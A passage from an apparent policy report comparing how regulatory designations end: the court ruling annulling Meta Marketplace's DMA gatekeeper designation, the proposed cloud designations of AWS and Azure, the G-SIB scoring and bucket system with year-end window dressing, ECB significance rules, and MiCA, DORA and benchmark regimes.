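The court held that Meta still had an interest in seeking annulment after the repeal. Meta had been required to comply with the DMA for Marketplace from 7 March 2024, and the repeal, unlike an annulment, did not undo that obligation for the period up to 23 April 2025. The repeal also did not amount to an admission that the original decision was unlawful. The court recalled that a firm may also want an annulment to stop the authority from repeating the mistake, or as the basis for a damages claim.

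On 3 June 2026 the court annulled the designation of Marketplace and upheld that of Messenger. The Commission had treated Marketplace's July 2023 listing limits as irrelevant because it thought it had to look at the last three financial years, 2020 to 2022. The court found that Article 3(2) requires this only when assessing whether a service reached the user thresholds. The DMA sets no look-back period for the qualitative question of what kind of service it is, so that question falls under the ordinary rule that a decision must be correct on the facts of the day the authority adopts it.

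The Commission gave up its position on this point at the hearing. It would have been hard to defend anyway. The DMA's implementing rules require a firm to report any material change while the Commission is considering its notification, which would make little sense if the Commission could ignore those changes.

An error of law does not lead to annulment if it could not have affected the outcome, and the Commission argued that it had considered the July limits after all. So the court examined the decision's passage on the limits, which it called "vague and hypothetical". The Commission had written that users with 20 furniture listings a month could still be businesses "depending on the factual circumstances", but did not specify any. It had also described the limits as future ones, although Meta had told it on 3 August that they were already in force.

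By the Commission's own measure, a power seller had at least 28 listings in a month, but nobody could now post more than 20 in a category. Meta said Marketplace therefore had no business users left by that measure, and the Commission did not contradict it. In court, the Commission pointed out that 20 listings a month still allow 240 a year and that one listing can offer many items. Both points are sensible, but neither was in the decision, and the court did not let the Commission add reasons afterwards.

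The court therefore annulled the designation because of a legal error about the relevant period and missing reasons. It did not decide whether Marketplace was in fact an intermediation service in September 2023, and the same designation might have survived with better reasons. Meta went further, saying the judgment "confirms that it should not have been designated in the first place", as quoted in Republic World's *Meta Loses Challenge Against EU Gatekeeper Label for Messenger*.

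Agence Europe's *European Commission expects "limited" impact following cancellation of Meta's designation as gatekeeper* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson called the annulment's impact "limited" because Marketplace had left the list long before. In practice that is mostly right. The annulment removes the basis for pursuing Meta over Marketplace's compliance during those 13 and a half months, but no such case is known. The Commission fined Meta €200 million under the DMA on the day of the repeal, and the annulment would have mattered much more if that fine had been for breaching Meta's obligations for Marketplace. The fine instead concerned the choice Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users between consenting to personalised advertising and paying for a subscription, as SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* explains.

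Meta needed both routes because each covers something that the other cannot. The July limits came before the designation, so they could not count as a change of facts since then, and the Commission based its repeal on the measures of December 2023 and January 2024. The court could not consider those later measures because they did not exist when the Commission made the designation decision.

The judgment also means that a firm seeking to end its designation by reducing its user numbers has to wait for a financial year to end. If it instead changes the service so much that it no longer fits the legal definition, it can ask the Commission to assess the current facts. This second route should be faster, though the Commission will want to see that the change is real. The court accepted that merely rewriting the terms of use for businesses does not usually take a service outside the definition.

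### The review due in September 2026

The Commission designated six of today's seven gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) on 5 September 2023. Their first three-yearly review, counted from that date, was due in September 2026. The Commission designated the seventh, Booking, on 13 May 2024, so its review is due by May 2027.

The Commission appears to have published no outcome of the review by early December 2026. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), a law firm article of 2 November, describes Alphabet's designation for eight services and its continuing disputes with the Commission but does not mention a review. This does not prove that the review is late, because the Commission has to adopt a decision only if the facts have changed. Outsiders cannot tell whether it looked at all six firms, found nothing new and closed the file, or has not started.

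A gatekeeper that thinks it should be released has nothing to challenge in court if a review ends without a decision. It would do better to request reconsideration under Article 4(1), with evidence of what has changed, because it can challenge a refusal if the new facts are substantial. Businesses that rely on the gatekeeper's duties also have an interest in the publication of reviews, because they cannot comment on a review they do not know about.

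Article 53 separately requires the Commission to assess the DMA itself every three years, and the Commission published the first assessment on time, on 28 April 2026. The *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concludes that the law is fit for purpose and needs no amendment. It covers the effects of the duties, the kinds of service the law should include and the Commission's enforcement, but not whether Google Search or TikTok still meets the requirements for designation. The next assessment is due in 2029, according to the accompanying *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026).

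Individual designations appear only in a footnote of the report, where the European Commission promises to keep checking whether services no longer meet the requirements and "must therefore be 'un-designated'". "Must" is stronger than the "may" in Article 4(1). A gatekeeper could quote this wording against the Commission, but a footnote in a report does not bind the Commission as the law does.

### Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services

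Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure rent out computing power and storage, mostly to other businesses. Neither meets the DMA's thresholds. Under Article 3(8), the Commission must still designate a firm that satisfies the three requirements without meeting all the thresholds. It must base the designation on a market investigation and on factors such as the firm's size, its number of users, its advantages in data and scale, and how hard it is for customers to leave. No presumption applies, so the Commission has to establish each requirement itself.

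The Commission opened investigations into AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025. On 25 June 2026 it told Amazon and Microsoft its preliminary view that it should designate them. The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* summarises the grounds. AWS and Azure are the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU, and they seem to have significantly outpaced competitors in capacity and investment. Their customers find it difficult or expensive to switch. The Commission also considers the companies' AI tools and partnerships a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud provider, and both services appear to keep much of the extra demand that AI creates. Pala (2026), in *EU moves to bring Amazon, Microsoft cloud services under tougher competition rules*, adds that the two have led the market for years, which the Commission takes as a sign of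 an entrenched position.

AWS objects that the European cloud market is competitive and that the Data Act, another EU law, already regulates how cloud services work together. Microsoft objects too, pointing to the growth of Google Cloud, the third-largest provider. The Commission puts AWS's share of the European market at about 30 percent and Azure's at 25 percent, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*.

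The final decision on AWS and Azure was still pending in early December 2026. In October the Commission had a draft and planned to adopt it in November, according to *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026). UA.News' *EU may designate Amazon and Microsoft cloud services as gatekeepers* relayed a report that the decision would come within weeks, though the timing could change. The investigation reached twelve months on 18 November, but the Commission only has to "endeavour" to finish within that time. If it designates the services in December, they will have to comply by June 2027.

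### How a status without numbers could end

If the Commission designates AWS, Amazon cannot have the designation repealed the way Meta did for Marketplace, which lost its status when it fell below the threshold of 10,000 business users. AWS would be designated despite not meeting the thresholds, so falling further below them would not by itself show that the designation is no longer justified.

Amazon would have to show a substantial change in the facts on which the Commission relied, and most of those facts are matters of degree. Suppose AWS's share of the European market fell from 30 to 20 percent. Neither Article 3 nor Article 4 gives a figure at which a cloud service stops being an important gateway. Because its case rests on several facts, the Commission could also reply that customers still find it hard to switch and that the AI tools still attract them. Article 4(1) allows repeal when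 *any* of the facts has changed substantially, but does not require it if the remaining facts are enough to support the designation.

Switching costs are one of the grounds for designation, and this ground could weaken within weeks of the decision if the further Data Act rules that apply from January 2027 make it cheaper to change provider. Amazon might then ask for a reassessment. But Article 3(8) requires the Commission to take foreseeable developments into account when it designates a firm in this way, and a rule with a known starting date is foreseeable. The Commission could answer that it had already considered the change. Amazon would have a better case if the new rules worked much better than expected.

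The DMA's duties also complicate review because they can change the facts behind a designation. Gatekeepers must let customers move their data and make certain services work with those of competitors. If this reduces lock-in at AWS, the problem might return once the duties ended. Article 4 does not say whether the Commission should assess a gatekeeper as it is under the duties or as it would be without them. Assessing the firm under the duties could release it too early, while assessing it without them would require the Commission to speculate about its future behaviour and could keep a designation going indefinitely.

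The burden of proof is also likely to shift to the company when it requests a repeal. The Commission has to show that a service below the thresholds meets the requirements for designation, but it repealed the designation of Marketplace at Meta's request because Meta had demonstrated a substantial change. If the Commission took the same approach to AWS, Amazon would have to disprove a broad judgement about a whole market, much of it based on information held by competitors and customers. The Commission has to gather that information itself at the three-yearly review, so the review matters more to AWS and Azure than to a service whose user numbers anyone can track each year.

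The Commission could make it easier to end a designation later by stating in the designation decision which facts were decisive and roughly how much they would have to change. The DMA does not require this, and a regulator may not want to limit its own discretion. But the Marketplace judgment has shown the risk of giving vague reasons, and a decision that explains precisely why a service is a gateway also gives the Commission and the gatekeeper a baseline for the review three years later.

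## How global banks are ranked again every year

The largest international banks go through a review every year, and the results appear in a public list each November. Gatekeepers under the DMA have a review every three years, and its outcome may never become public. A bank does not apply to leave the list and has little to contest, because its place depends almost entirely on a score. The score compares the bank with other large banks, so it can lose its status even if it has not changed.

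### Who draws up the list

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree common standards, writes the ranking method and approves the yearly results. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up in 2009, then publishes the list of global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. Neither body can oblige a bank to do anything. The Basel Committee (2026) notes that its decisions have no legal force and that it relies on its members' commitments.

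The binding rules come from EU and national law. Article 131 of the Capital Requirements Directive requires each member state to choose an authority to identify these banks and review the result every year. The directive calls the banks global systemically important institutions. Delegated Regulation 1222/2014, which the Commission adopted under the directive, sets the indicators and thresholds. It follows the Basel method closely, so the national results and the FSB's list normally match.

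In November 2026, the French supervisor ACPR notified BNP Paribas of its category and capital requirement, according to Boursorama's *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de l'ACPR* (2026). The bank has to comply with the ACPR's decision, and any legal challenge would have to target that decision because the FSB's list has no legal effect of its own.

### How the score works

The method uses thirteen indicators in five categories, and each category makes up 20 percent of the score:

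| Category | Indicators | Weight of each indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 20% |
| Ties to other institutions | Claims on other financial institutions; debts to them; securities the bank has issued | 6.67% |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody for clients; payments | 6.67% |
| Substitutability (continued) | Share and bond issues underwritten for clients; trading volume | 3.33% |
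| Complexity | Face value of privately traded derivatives; assets that are hard to value; securities held for trading or sale | 6.67% |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims; foreign liabilities | 10% |

For each indicator, the calculation is:

indicator score = (the bank's amount ÷ the total for the sample) × 10,000

The sample consists mainly of the world's 75 largest banks. If a hypothetical bank has €1.5 trillion of the sample's €100 trillion in total exposures, its 1.5 percent share gives it 150 points for size. Size makes up a fifth of the score, so this adds 30 points to the final figure. The rest comes from the same calculation for the other twelve indicators.

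A final score of 130 therefore means, roughly, that the bank accounts for 1.3 percent of the sample's activity. A cap limits the substitutability category's contribution to 100 points of the total. A few banks dominate custody and payments, and without the cap these services alone could push them up several levels.

A bank that scores 130 or more is a G-SIB. Above that cut-off, each bucket is 100 points wide. Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) gives the full list for 2026:

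| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Seven banks, including Barclays, Groupe Crédit Agricole and UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Sixteen banks, including Deutsche Bank, MUFG and Santander |

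The percentages refer to risk-weighted assets, which are the bank's loans and investments weighted by risk. The bank must hold the extra capital as common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. A bank with €600 billion of risk-weighted assets must hold another €3 billion of equity if it moves from bucket 1 to bucket 2. According to Portfolio, regulators try to keep the top bucket empty, and its much higher rate is meant to deter banks from growing into it.

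G-SIBs must also hold debt that authorities can write down or convert into shares in a crisis, and prepare plans for their own orderly failure. The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) adds closer supervision of how they manage risk. These duties do not rise with the bucket in the same graduated way as the capital buffer, so they depend mainly on whether a bank is on the list.

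Supervisors can depart from the score, but only in exceptional cases under the Basel rules. They must base their judgement on the damage a bank's failure would do worldwide, regardless of how likely it is to fail. When the first list was drawn up in 2011, home supervisors added two banks that had scored too low to qualify.

Article 131 lets a national authority include a bank that scores below 130, or move a listed bank to a higher subcategory, but gives it no general power to leave out a bank that scores above 130. A bank with a score of 131 therefore cannot argue, as Apple successfully did for Apple Maps under the DMA, that its score overstates its importance.

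### Losing the status by standing still

Suppose a bank scores 135 and reports the same figures a year later, while every sample total has grown by 5.5 percent. Each of the bank's shares shrinks by a factor of 1.055, so its score falls to 135 ÷ 1.055, or about 128. This is below the cut-off of 130, so the bank leaves the list. Growth of about 4 percent would have been enough to remove it. If the totals grew by 5.5 percent every year, even a bank that started with 200 points and kept reporting the same figures would drop off in the ninth year.

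Whether this is sensible depends on the category. If other banks' payment businesses have grown, those banks can more easily take over a failed bank's customers, so a bank with a smaller share is less critical. This is harder to defend for size, because rescuing a bank with €1.5 trillion of exposures costs about the same whether its competitors are large or small, although a growing economy can bear the cost more easily.

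The relative score also does not reflect growth that all banks share. If every bank in the sample doubled its balance sheet, no score would change, even though the system would be more dangerous. Exchange rates add some noise. Because the calculation converts everything into euros, a stronger dollar raises the American banks' shares even if they do no new business.

The main advantage is that the cut-off, unlike an absolute threshold such as the DSA's, needs no updating for inflation or economic growth. When the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, adopted its own capital surcharge in 2015, it combined the two approaches by adding a second score that uses fixed coefficients in place of the current sample totals. A bank whose own figures do not change keeps the same second score whatever its competitors do, but inflation slowly raises every bank's score until someone adjusts the coefficients.

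A bank near the cut-off also cannot know its score in advance. It knows its own figures at the end of December, but the sample totals depend on dozens of competitors. The Basel Committee (2025) published the totals for the 2025 assessment only on 27 November, alongside the FSB's list. Anyone can then check the arithmetic, but a bank can no longer change its figures. Providers of AI models are in a similar position, because their models' status also depends on what competitors do.

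### When the method moves a bank

A change in the method can have the same effect as a change in the sample. The most contentious example is the treatment of borders within Europe. The cross-border category makes up a fifth of the score, and a loan by a French bank to an Italian company counts as foreign. European governments object that such a loan is closer to a domestic one because both countries belong to the banking union, which has a common supervisor and common rules for failing banks.

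In 2022, the Basel Committee agreed to a compromise under which it calculates a second score for the banking union's G-SIBs that treats their business within the union as domestic. Supervisors then recognise 66 percent of the resulting reduction in score when they assign each bank to a bucket, according to *EU G-Sibs’ score win is political boost, but no panacea*, an article on the trade site Risk.net.

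A hypothetical bank scores 340, which puts it in bucket 3, and 120 of those points come from cross-border activity. Half of that activity is within the banking union, so treating it as domestic would remove about 60 points. Supervisors could recognise 66 percent of that reduction, or about 40 points, which would lower the bank's score to 300 and move it to bucket 2. Its extra capital requirement would then fall by half a percentage point, even though its loans had not changed.

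Article 131 lets the authority use the adjusted score to move a G-SIB to a lower bucket, but not to take it off the list. A bank that scores 135 before the adjustment and 125 after it remains a G-SIB in bucket 1.

The treatment halves BNP Paribas' cross-border G-SIB activity, and a new Basel Committee consultation could make the treatment permanent (Mok, 2026, *EU carve-out halves BNP Paribas' cross-border G-Sib activity*). The Committee announced in May 2026 that it would consult on whether to embed the treatment in the G-SIB framework, to improve its governance and transparency. The consultation began on 16 October as part of a wider review of the method.

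Another proposed change would raise the reporting threshold from €200 billion to €350 billion in total exposures. Banks above the threshold must disclose their indicators even if they are far from G-SIB status. The change could spare 24 banks, about 60 percent of the additional reporting pool, according to Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*. This would save work, but supervisors would have less warning of a bank growing towards the cut-off.

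The Basel Committee no longer reviews the method on a fixed schedule. It used to do so every three years, but it put that cycle on hold and then replaced it with a different approach in 2021. The Committee can change the method whenever its members agree, although the banks are reassessed every year.

### From the data to the capital requirement

The FSB published the 2026 list on 25 November, using data from the end of 2025, almost 11 months earlier. Banks compiled the data under the Basel Committee's *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026), dated 20 January. In the previous round, the Basel Committee (2025) approved the results on 2 October and then submitted them to the FSB.

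Only two banks changed buckets. BNP Paribas rose from bucket 2 to bucket 3, which raises its extra capital requirement from 1.5 to 2 percent from 1 January 2028. MUFG, Japan's largest bank, fell from bucket 2 to bucket 1, which lowers its requirement from 1.5 to 1 percent. A decrease normally applies immediately, unless the national authority delays it.

For the 2025 list, most banks reported data as of 31 December 2024. Those data were almost 11 months old when the list appeared, and will be two years old when BNP Paribas has to meet the higher requirement. The Canadian banks used 31 October 2024, four Australian banks 30 September 2024, and the Indian and Japanese banks 31 March 2025, so the scores compared balance sheets up to six months apart.

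Using older data is tolerable for banks because their balance sheets usually change slowly. Credit Suisse was an exception. The FSB confirmed it in the lowest bucket in November 2022, and four months later the Swiss authorities arranged its emergency sale to UBS. Fresher data would not have given much more warning, since the score measures how much damage a failure would do, not how likely one is. But Credit Suisse remained on the official list until November 2023, months after UBS completed the takeover.

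Increases in a bank's capital requirement are delayed because the bank needs time to build up capital from its profits or by selling shares, whereas it can stop holding extra capital at once. Requirements therefore fall faster than they rise, which is the reverse of hysteresis. The European Central Bank does the opposite when it decides which banks to supervise directly, since it normally waits three years before releasing one that has become too small.

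An increase may also never take effect. The FSB will publish its next list in November 2027, before BNP Paribas has to meet the 2 percent requirement. If that list puts the bank back in bucket 2 and the lower rate applies immediately, the bank will never have to hold the higher G-SIB buffer. According to Boursorama, BNP Paribas says its leverage requirement will rise only if it keeps the same classification in 2027. That classification will be based on data from the end of December 2026, about five weeks after the bank learned that it had moved up.

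Moving up a bucket matters less for BNP Paribas than the two percentages suggest, because the ACPR also classifies it as systemically important within Europe, with a separate buffer of 1.75 percent in 2027 and 2 percent from 2028. Only the higher of the two buffers applies, so the bank would need the 2 percent in 2028 even if it returned to bucket 2. The move would still raise its leverage requirement, which compares capital with total exposures regardless of risk, from 3.85 to 4.10 percent.

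The second buffer also reduces the effect of leaving the global list. UniCredit left the list in 2023 but still has to hold extra capital because it is systemically important in Italy. A bank that loses its global status therefore moves down one level of regulation, and the authorities run a smaller risk if they release it too early.

### Who has joined and left since 2011

The FSB has updated the list fifteen times since the first one in 2011. Eight of those updates changed its membership:

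| List | Joined | Left | Banks on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | (first list) | | 29 |
| 2012 | BBVA, Standard Chartered | Commerzbank, Dexia, Lloyds | 28 |
| 2013 | ICBC | | 29 |
| 2014 | Agricultural Bank of China | | 30 |
| 2015 | China Construction Bank | BBVA | 30 |
| 2017 | Royal Bank of Canada | Groupe BPCE | 30 |
| 2018 | Groupe BPCE | Nordea, Royal Bank of Scotland | 29 |
| 2019 | Toronto-Dominion | | 30 |
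| 2023 | Bank of Communications | Credit Suisse, UniCredit | 29 |

The list has had nine entries and nine exits in fifteen years, or about one exit for every fifty banks reviewed. The same 29 banks have been on it since 2023 (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). Two exits had little to do with the score. Dexia was already being wound down when it left, and Credit Suisse had become part of UBS. The other seven banks left because they had become less important by the Committee's measure.

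The exits show that banks have a realistic prospect of release, which is not yet clear under the DMA or the DSA, with one release each. They also show that without hysteresis, meaning a lower threshold for leaving the list than for joining it, banks can move on and off quickly. The French group BPCE left in 2017 and returned a year later. Its exit was one of seven changes to the 2017 list covered in GlobalCapital's *European banks move down G-SIB ranks*. The Spanish bank BBVA stayed on the list for only three years.

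Banks move between buckets more often than they enter or leave the list. The 2024, 2025 and 2026 lists contained seven such moves. In 2024, Groupe Crédit Agricole moved up and Bank of America moved down. In 2025, Bank of America and ICBC moved up and Deutsche Bank moved down (FSB, 2025). Bank of America had also moved up in 2022, so it changed buckets three times in four years.

Such a bank probably has a score close to the line between two buckets, so a change of a few points can move it from one to the other. The reversals affect Bank of America less than they would a European bank, because the Federal Reserve sets the actual requirement for American G-SIBs. For other banks, a gap between the score for moving up and the score for moving down would prevent these reversals. The Basel rules have no such gap, either between buckets or at the cut-off of 130.

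The FSB attributes most of the changes in 2025 to the banks' own activities, above all in the complexity category. Portfolio reports the same explanation for 2026. This suggests that growth at other banks has not been the main cause of recent moves, although it affects every bank's score to some extent. But complexity is also one of the categories in which a bank can most easily lower its score temporarily.

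### Shrinking at year-end

Most banks report the amounts they hold on a single day, usually 31 December, so a bank can lower its score by holding less on that day. Regulators call this *window dressing*. Suppose a bank would score 236, which falls in bucket 2, and holds 5 percent of the sample's derivatives by face value. It gets 500 points on the derivatives indicator, which add about 33 to its final score. If it closes a quarter of these contracts in December, its score falls by about 8 points to 228, which is in bucket 1. With €600 billion of risk-weighted assets, it then needs €3 billion less equity, and it can replace the contracts in January.

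The relative score makes this worse because when one bank shrinks, the sample total falls slightly and every other bank's share rises. If all the banks in the sample cut their derivatives by a quarter, none would lower its score. But the score of a bank that did not cut would rise, so each bank has a reason to shrink because it expects the others to.

A bank's activity may fall in December for reasons other than an effort to lower its score, because markets are quiet at the end of the year and some countries charge levies based on year-end balance sheets. Researchers therefore have to compare banks that have a lot to gain from a lower score with banks that have little. In *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, a European Central Bank working paper, Behn, Mangiante, Parisi and colleagues (2019) found that systemically important banks reduced a range of activities at year-end, and that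 the reductions were larger at banks with stronger incentives and at banks that could adjust their balance sheets more easily.

The Basel Committee commissioned more evidence from its own members' data. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) used a quantitative impact study, in which the Committee collects extra figures from banks to test a rule, and concluded that the G-SIB framework causes window dressing. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that, in the Committee's research, window dressing by G-SIBs accounted for around half of the year-end contractions. The adjustments were especially large in derivatives. The other half of the contractions presumably has ordinary causes, so a regulator that treated every December decline as manipulation would be wrong about roughly half of the decline by volume.

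The Basel Committee's consultation paper *Global systemically important banks* (March 2024) called window dressing "unacceptable", arguing that it undermines the purpose of the rules and risks disrupting financial markets. If large banks withdraw together for two weeks, their customers may struggle to find someone to trade with or borrow from.

Finadium, a research firm, summarised the proposed remedy as calculating the indicators from average values over the reporting year. In the example above, cutting derivatives by a quarter for two weeks lowers the year-end figure by 25 percent but a daily average by only about 1 percent, so the bank's score would fall by about a third of a point instead of 8 points. With an average of monthly readings, a cut that covered only the December reading would lower the figure by about 2 percent, still too little to justify the effort for most banks.

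Averaging makes more work for banks, which have to produce reliable figures for many more dates. In a joint response, GFMA, a lobby group for large financial firms, and two other industry associations referred to "perceived" window dressing, asked the Committee to frame the change as a minimum standard, and wanted national authorities to settle their own approach only after the Committee had finished. An analyst quoted in Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* acknowledged uncertainties in the data but considered some form of averaging highly likely, since the Committee already used it for leverage ratios.

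The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments against window dressing on 16 October 2026, more than two and a half years after the consultation opened. The 2024 proposal set a start date of 1 January 2027, too late for the assessment based on end-2026 data, so banks could still have lowered their scores by shrinking in December 2026.

A switch to averages would also change some banks' scores in its first year, even if their business stayed the same. A bank that stayed below 130 only by shrinking each December would join the list. The score of a bank that never did this could fall, because its competitors' shares would rise to their true level.

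## Other EU designations in banking, crypto-assets, benchmarks and telecoms

A single low score is enough to take a bank off the global list, but a bank normally leaves the direct supervision of the European Central Bank (ECB) only after failing to meet the relevant criteria for three calendar years in a row. The three-year rule is the clearest case of hysteresis in the EU's exit rules. The regimes for crypto-assets, technology suppliers, benchmarks and telecoms operators rely on scheduled reviews instead, and none sets a comparable waiting period.

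### Three years to leave the ECB's supervision

The ECB directly supervises the "significant" banks of the euro area and of the other countries that have joined the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), while national authorities supervise the rest. According to the ECB's *Significance Assessment* (2025), it supervised 112 significant institutions from 1 January 2026, and 2,139 others were less significant. The SSM Framework Regulation, reproduced in the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision Volume 1*, sets out how a bank moves between these groups.

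A bank is significant if it meets any one of these criteria:

- it has more than €30 billion in total assets;
- it has at least €5 billion in assets, and they equal at least 20 percent of its country's GDP;
- it has more than €5 billion in assets and does a large share of its business in other participating countries;
- it has requested or received direct aid from the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund;
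- it is one of the three most significant banks in its country.

The regulation calls a bank's status as significant a classification, but it works like a designation because the ECB takes a decision on each bank. A bank qualifies if it meets one criterion in one year. The ECB must give the bank at least a month's notice before taking over direct supervision, or a week in rescue cases, and must take over within a year.

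Under Article 47, a bank designated for its size, national importance or cross-border business loses the designation only after three consecutive calendar years in which it met none of those criteria. A bank whose assets fall below €30 billion therefore keeps the designation if they still equal a fifth of its country's GDP.

Suppose a bank becomes significant with €31 billion in assets at the end of year 1, then reports €29 billion for years 2 and 3. It would qualify for release with €29.9 billion at the end of year 4, but with €30.1 billion the count would start again and it could not qualify until after year 7. A difference of €200 million, well under 1 percent of its assets, would delay its release by at least three years.

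The ECB's *Guide to banking supervision* (2014) called this a "moderation mechanism" and gave the example of a bank whose assets fluctuate around €30 billion. Each change of supervisor requires the outgoing authority to write a report on the bank's history and risks, and a new team to get to know the bank. Waiting is also a fairly small burden for the bank, since most of the same banking law applies under either supervisor.

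The Estonian group LHV shows how the three-year count can restart. It became significant on 1 January 2023, according to Finantsinspektsioon's *The European Central Bank carried out an assessment of the assets* (2024). It later stopped meeting the national importance criterion, which started the count, but its assets again reached 20 percent of Estonian GDP at the end of 2024. The ECB (2025) recorded that this interrupted the count. If LHV met no criterion in 2025, 2026 and 2027, the 2028 review could end its significant status, probably from January 2029.

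The asset threshold under the GDP criterion also changes with GDP. In a country with a GDP of €40 billion, the threshold is €8 billion. If GDP grows by 5 percent, the threshold rises to €8.4 billion, and a bank with €8.2 billion in assets falls below it even though its assets haven't changed. Similarly, a global bank can lose points when its competitors grow.

Few banks complete the three years required for reclassification as less significant. Permanent tsb, an Irish bank, did so in 2018, according to the ECB's *Assessing the significance of banks* (2018). In the 2025 annual review, the ECB reclassified no banks in either direction.

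### Exceptions to the three years

The waiting period makes sense only if the change might reverse. Article 52(3) therefore lets the ECB set the period aside in exceptional circumstances, such as a merger, the sale of a large division, a sale that takes the bank out of its group, or a final decision to wind up the bank. Banco Europeo de Finanzas was significant only because it belonged to the Spanish group Unicaja, which sold it to an Andorran bank on 28 July 2025. The ECB reclassified it as less significant with effect from 23 October, and the national authority took over its supervision a month later.

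A separate rule applies to banks that sought rescue aid. If the fund refuses the aid, the ECB can end the status without a waiting period. If the bank received aid, the ECB must wait three calendar years after the bank has repaid the money or the aid has ended.

The ECB may also take over supervision of a bank that meets none of the criteria, if this is necessary to apply high supervisory standards consistently. Article 47(4) sets no fixed period before this supervision can end and leaves the decision to the ECB's "reasonable discretion". The ECB has supervised the Lithuanian bank Artea on this ground since 2025. Before that, Artea qualified as one of the country's three most significant banks. The ECB also used its discretion to take over supervision of Revolut's European holding company, which is in Lithuania too. The company's assets have since passed 20 percent of Lithuanian GDP, so it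 must now meet the three-year rule to leave ECB supervision.

A bank that meets a criterion for direct ECB supervision can ask to stay with its national authority because of "particular circumstances". Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, a German development bank, argued that its low risk was such a circumstance, and lost in the Court of Justice in 2019. The exception applies only if direct ECB supervision would be inappropriate for the bank, and showing that a national authority could supervise it adequately is not enough.

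Article 48 of the SSM Framework Regulation also settles what happens to pending cases, a question the DSA leaves open in Stripchat's case. If the ECB or a national authority has formally opened a procedure that requires a decision and cannot finish it before the bank changes supervisor, that authority remains competent and keeps the powers it needs to finish, so a bank cannot stop a pending case by becoming smaller.

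### Crypto-asset tokens

The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) covers tokens designed to keep a stable value. An e-money token tracks one official currency, and an asset-referenced token tracks something else, such as gold or several currencies. The European Banking Authority (EBA) classifies a token as significant if it meets at least three of the criteria in Article 43. These include having more than 10 million holders and a value above €5 billion, as set out in Better Regulation's *Article 43 Classification of asset-referenced tokens as significant asset-referenced tokens*. Another is that the issuer is a gatekeeper under the DMA, so if the Commission repealed that designation, the token could stop being classified as significant.

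An asset-referenced token must meet three criteria either in the first report that the national authority sends after authorisation or in two consecutive reports. The authority sends these reports at least twice a year. The EBA then takes over supervision of the token's issuer within 20 working days.

Under Article 43(8), the EBA reassesses every significant token annually. If a token no longer meets the criteria, the EBA must prepare a draft decision to end its significant status, according to micawtf's *Article 43*. The issuer can comment before the EBA decides, and if the status ends, supervision returns to the national authority. Article 56 requires the same yearly reassessment of e-money tokens.

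The exit rule refers back to the entry test without adapting it. A token that met three criteria in one half-year and only two in the next no longer meets three in two consecutive reports, so one low report may be enough for it to lose the status. The EBA could also read the rule as requiring two low reports. No token appears to have lost the status so far, so the EBA has not had to decide which reading applies.

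The lack of a longer waiting period could be expensive for an issuer whose token is close to the threshold for being classed as significant. Issuers of asset-referenced tokens must generally hold own funds equal to at least 2 percent of the token's reserve, or 3 percent if the token is significant. For a reserve of €5 billion, the requirement would switch between €100 million and €150 million each time the token's status changed.

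### Technology suppliers to finance

Banks and insurers depend on a few technology firms, so the failure of one firm could disrupt many banks and insurers at once. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets the three European Supervisory Authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, designate such suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. They published the first list on 18 November 2025, according to Katten's *ESAs publish list of critical ICT third party service providers* (2025). ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) lists 19 suppliers, including Bloomberg, SAP, Deutsche Telekom and the European cloud subsidiaries of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

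Article 31(9) of DORA, reproduced by Springlex (2022), requires the authorities to update the list yearly. When deciding whether to add a supplier, they weigh how much damage its failure would do, how important its customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical functions and how easily they could replace it. The authorities notify the supplier, which has six weeks to respond. An unlisted supplier can also apply to join, and the authorities must decide within six months.

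Article 31 has no matching procedure for ending a designation. It sets no lower threshold, no waiting period and no deadline for answering a supplier that asks for removal. A supplier presumably loses its designation when the authorities reapply the criteria at a yearly update and find that it no longer meets them. To lose it sooner, a supplier can ask for repeal under the general case law if it has substantial new facts, such as the sale of its financial-sector business.

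The authorities have fresh data for each update because financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts and report on them every year. The registers show how many customers a supplier has lost, but they are less useful for judging whether the remaining customers could replace it. A supplier with fewer but more dependent customers might well stay on the list. The first yearly update is due in late 2026.

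### Critical benchmarks

A benchmark is a published figure that determines payments under financial contracts. Euribor, for example, is an interest rate based on what banks pay to borrow from each other, and many mortgage payments depend on it. According to Better Regulation's *Article 20 Critical benchmarks*, the Commission lists critical benchmarks and must review the list at least every two years. A benchmark qualifies as critical if it underlies at least €500 billion of financial instruments, contracts and investment funds. It can also qualify under other tests, including one with a €400 billion threshold for benchmarks with few or no suitable substitutes.

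Article 20 has no separate exit test. The Commission reapplies the entry conditions and amends the list after a committee of the member states votes. A benchmark that fell to €450 billion could therefore stay on the list if the market had no substitute for it.

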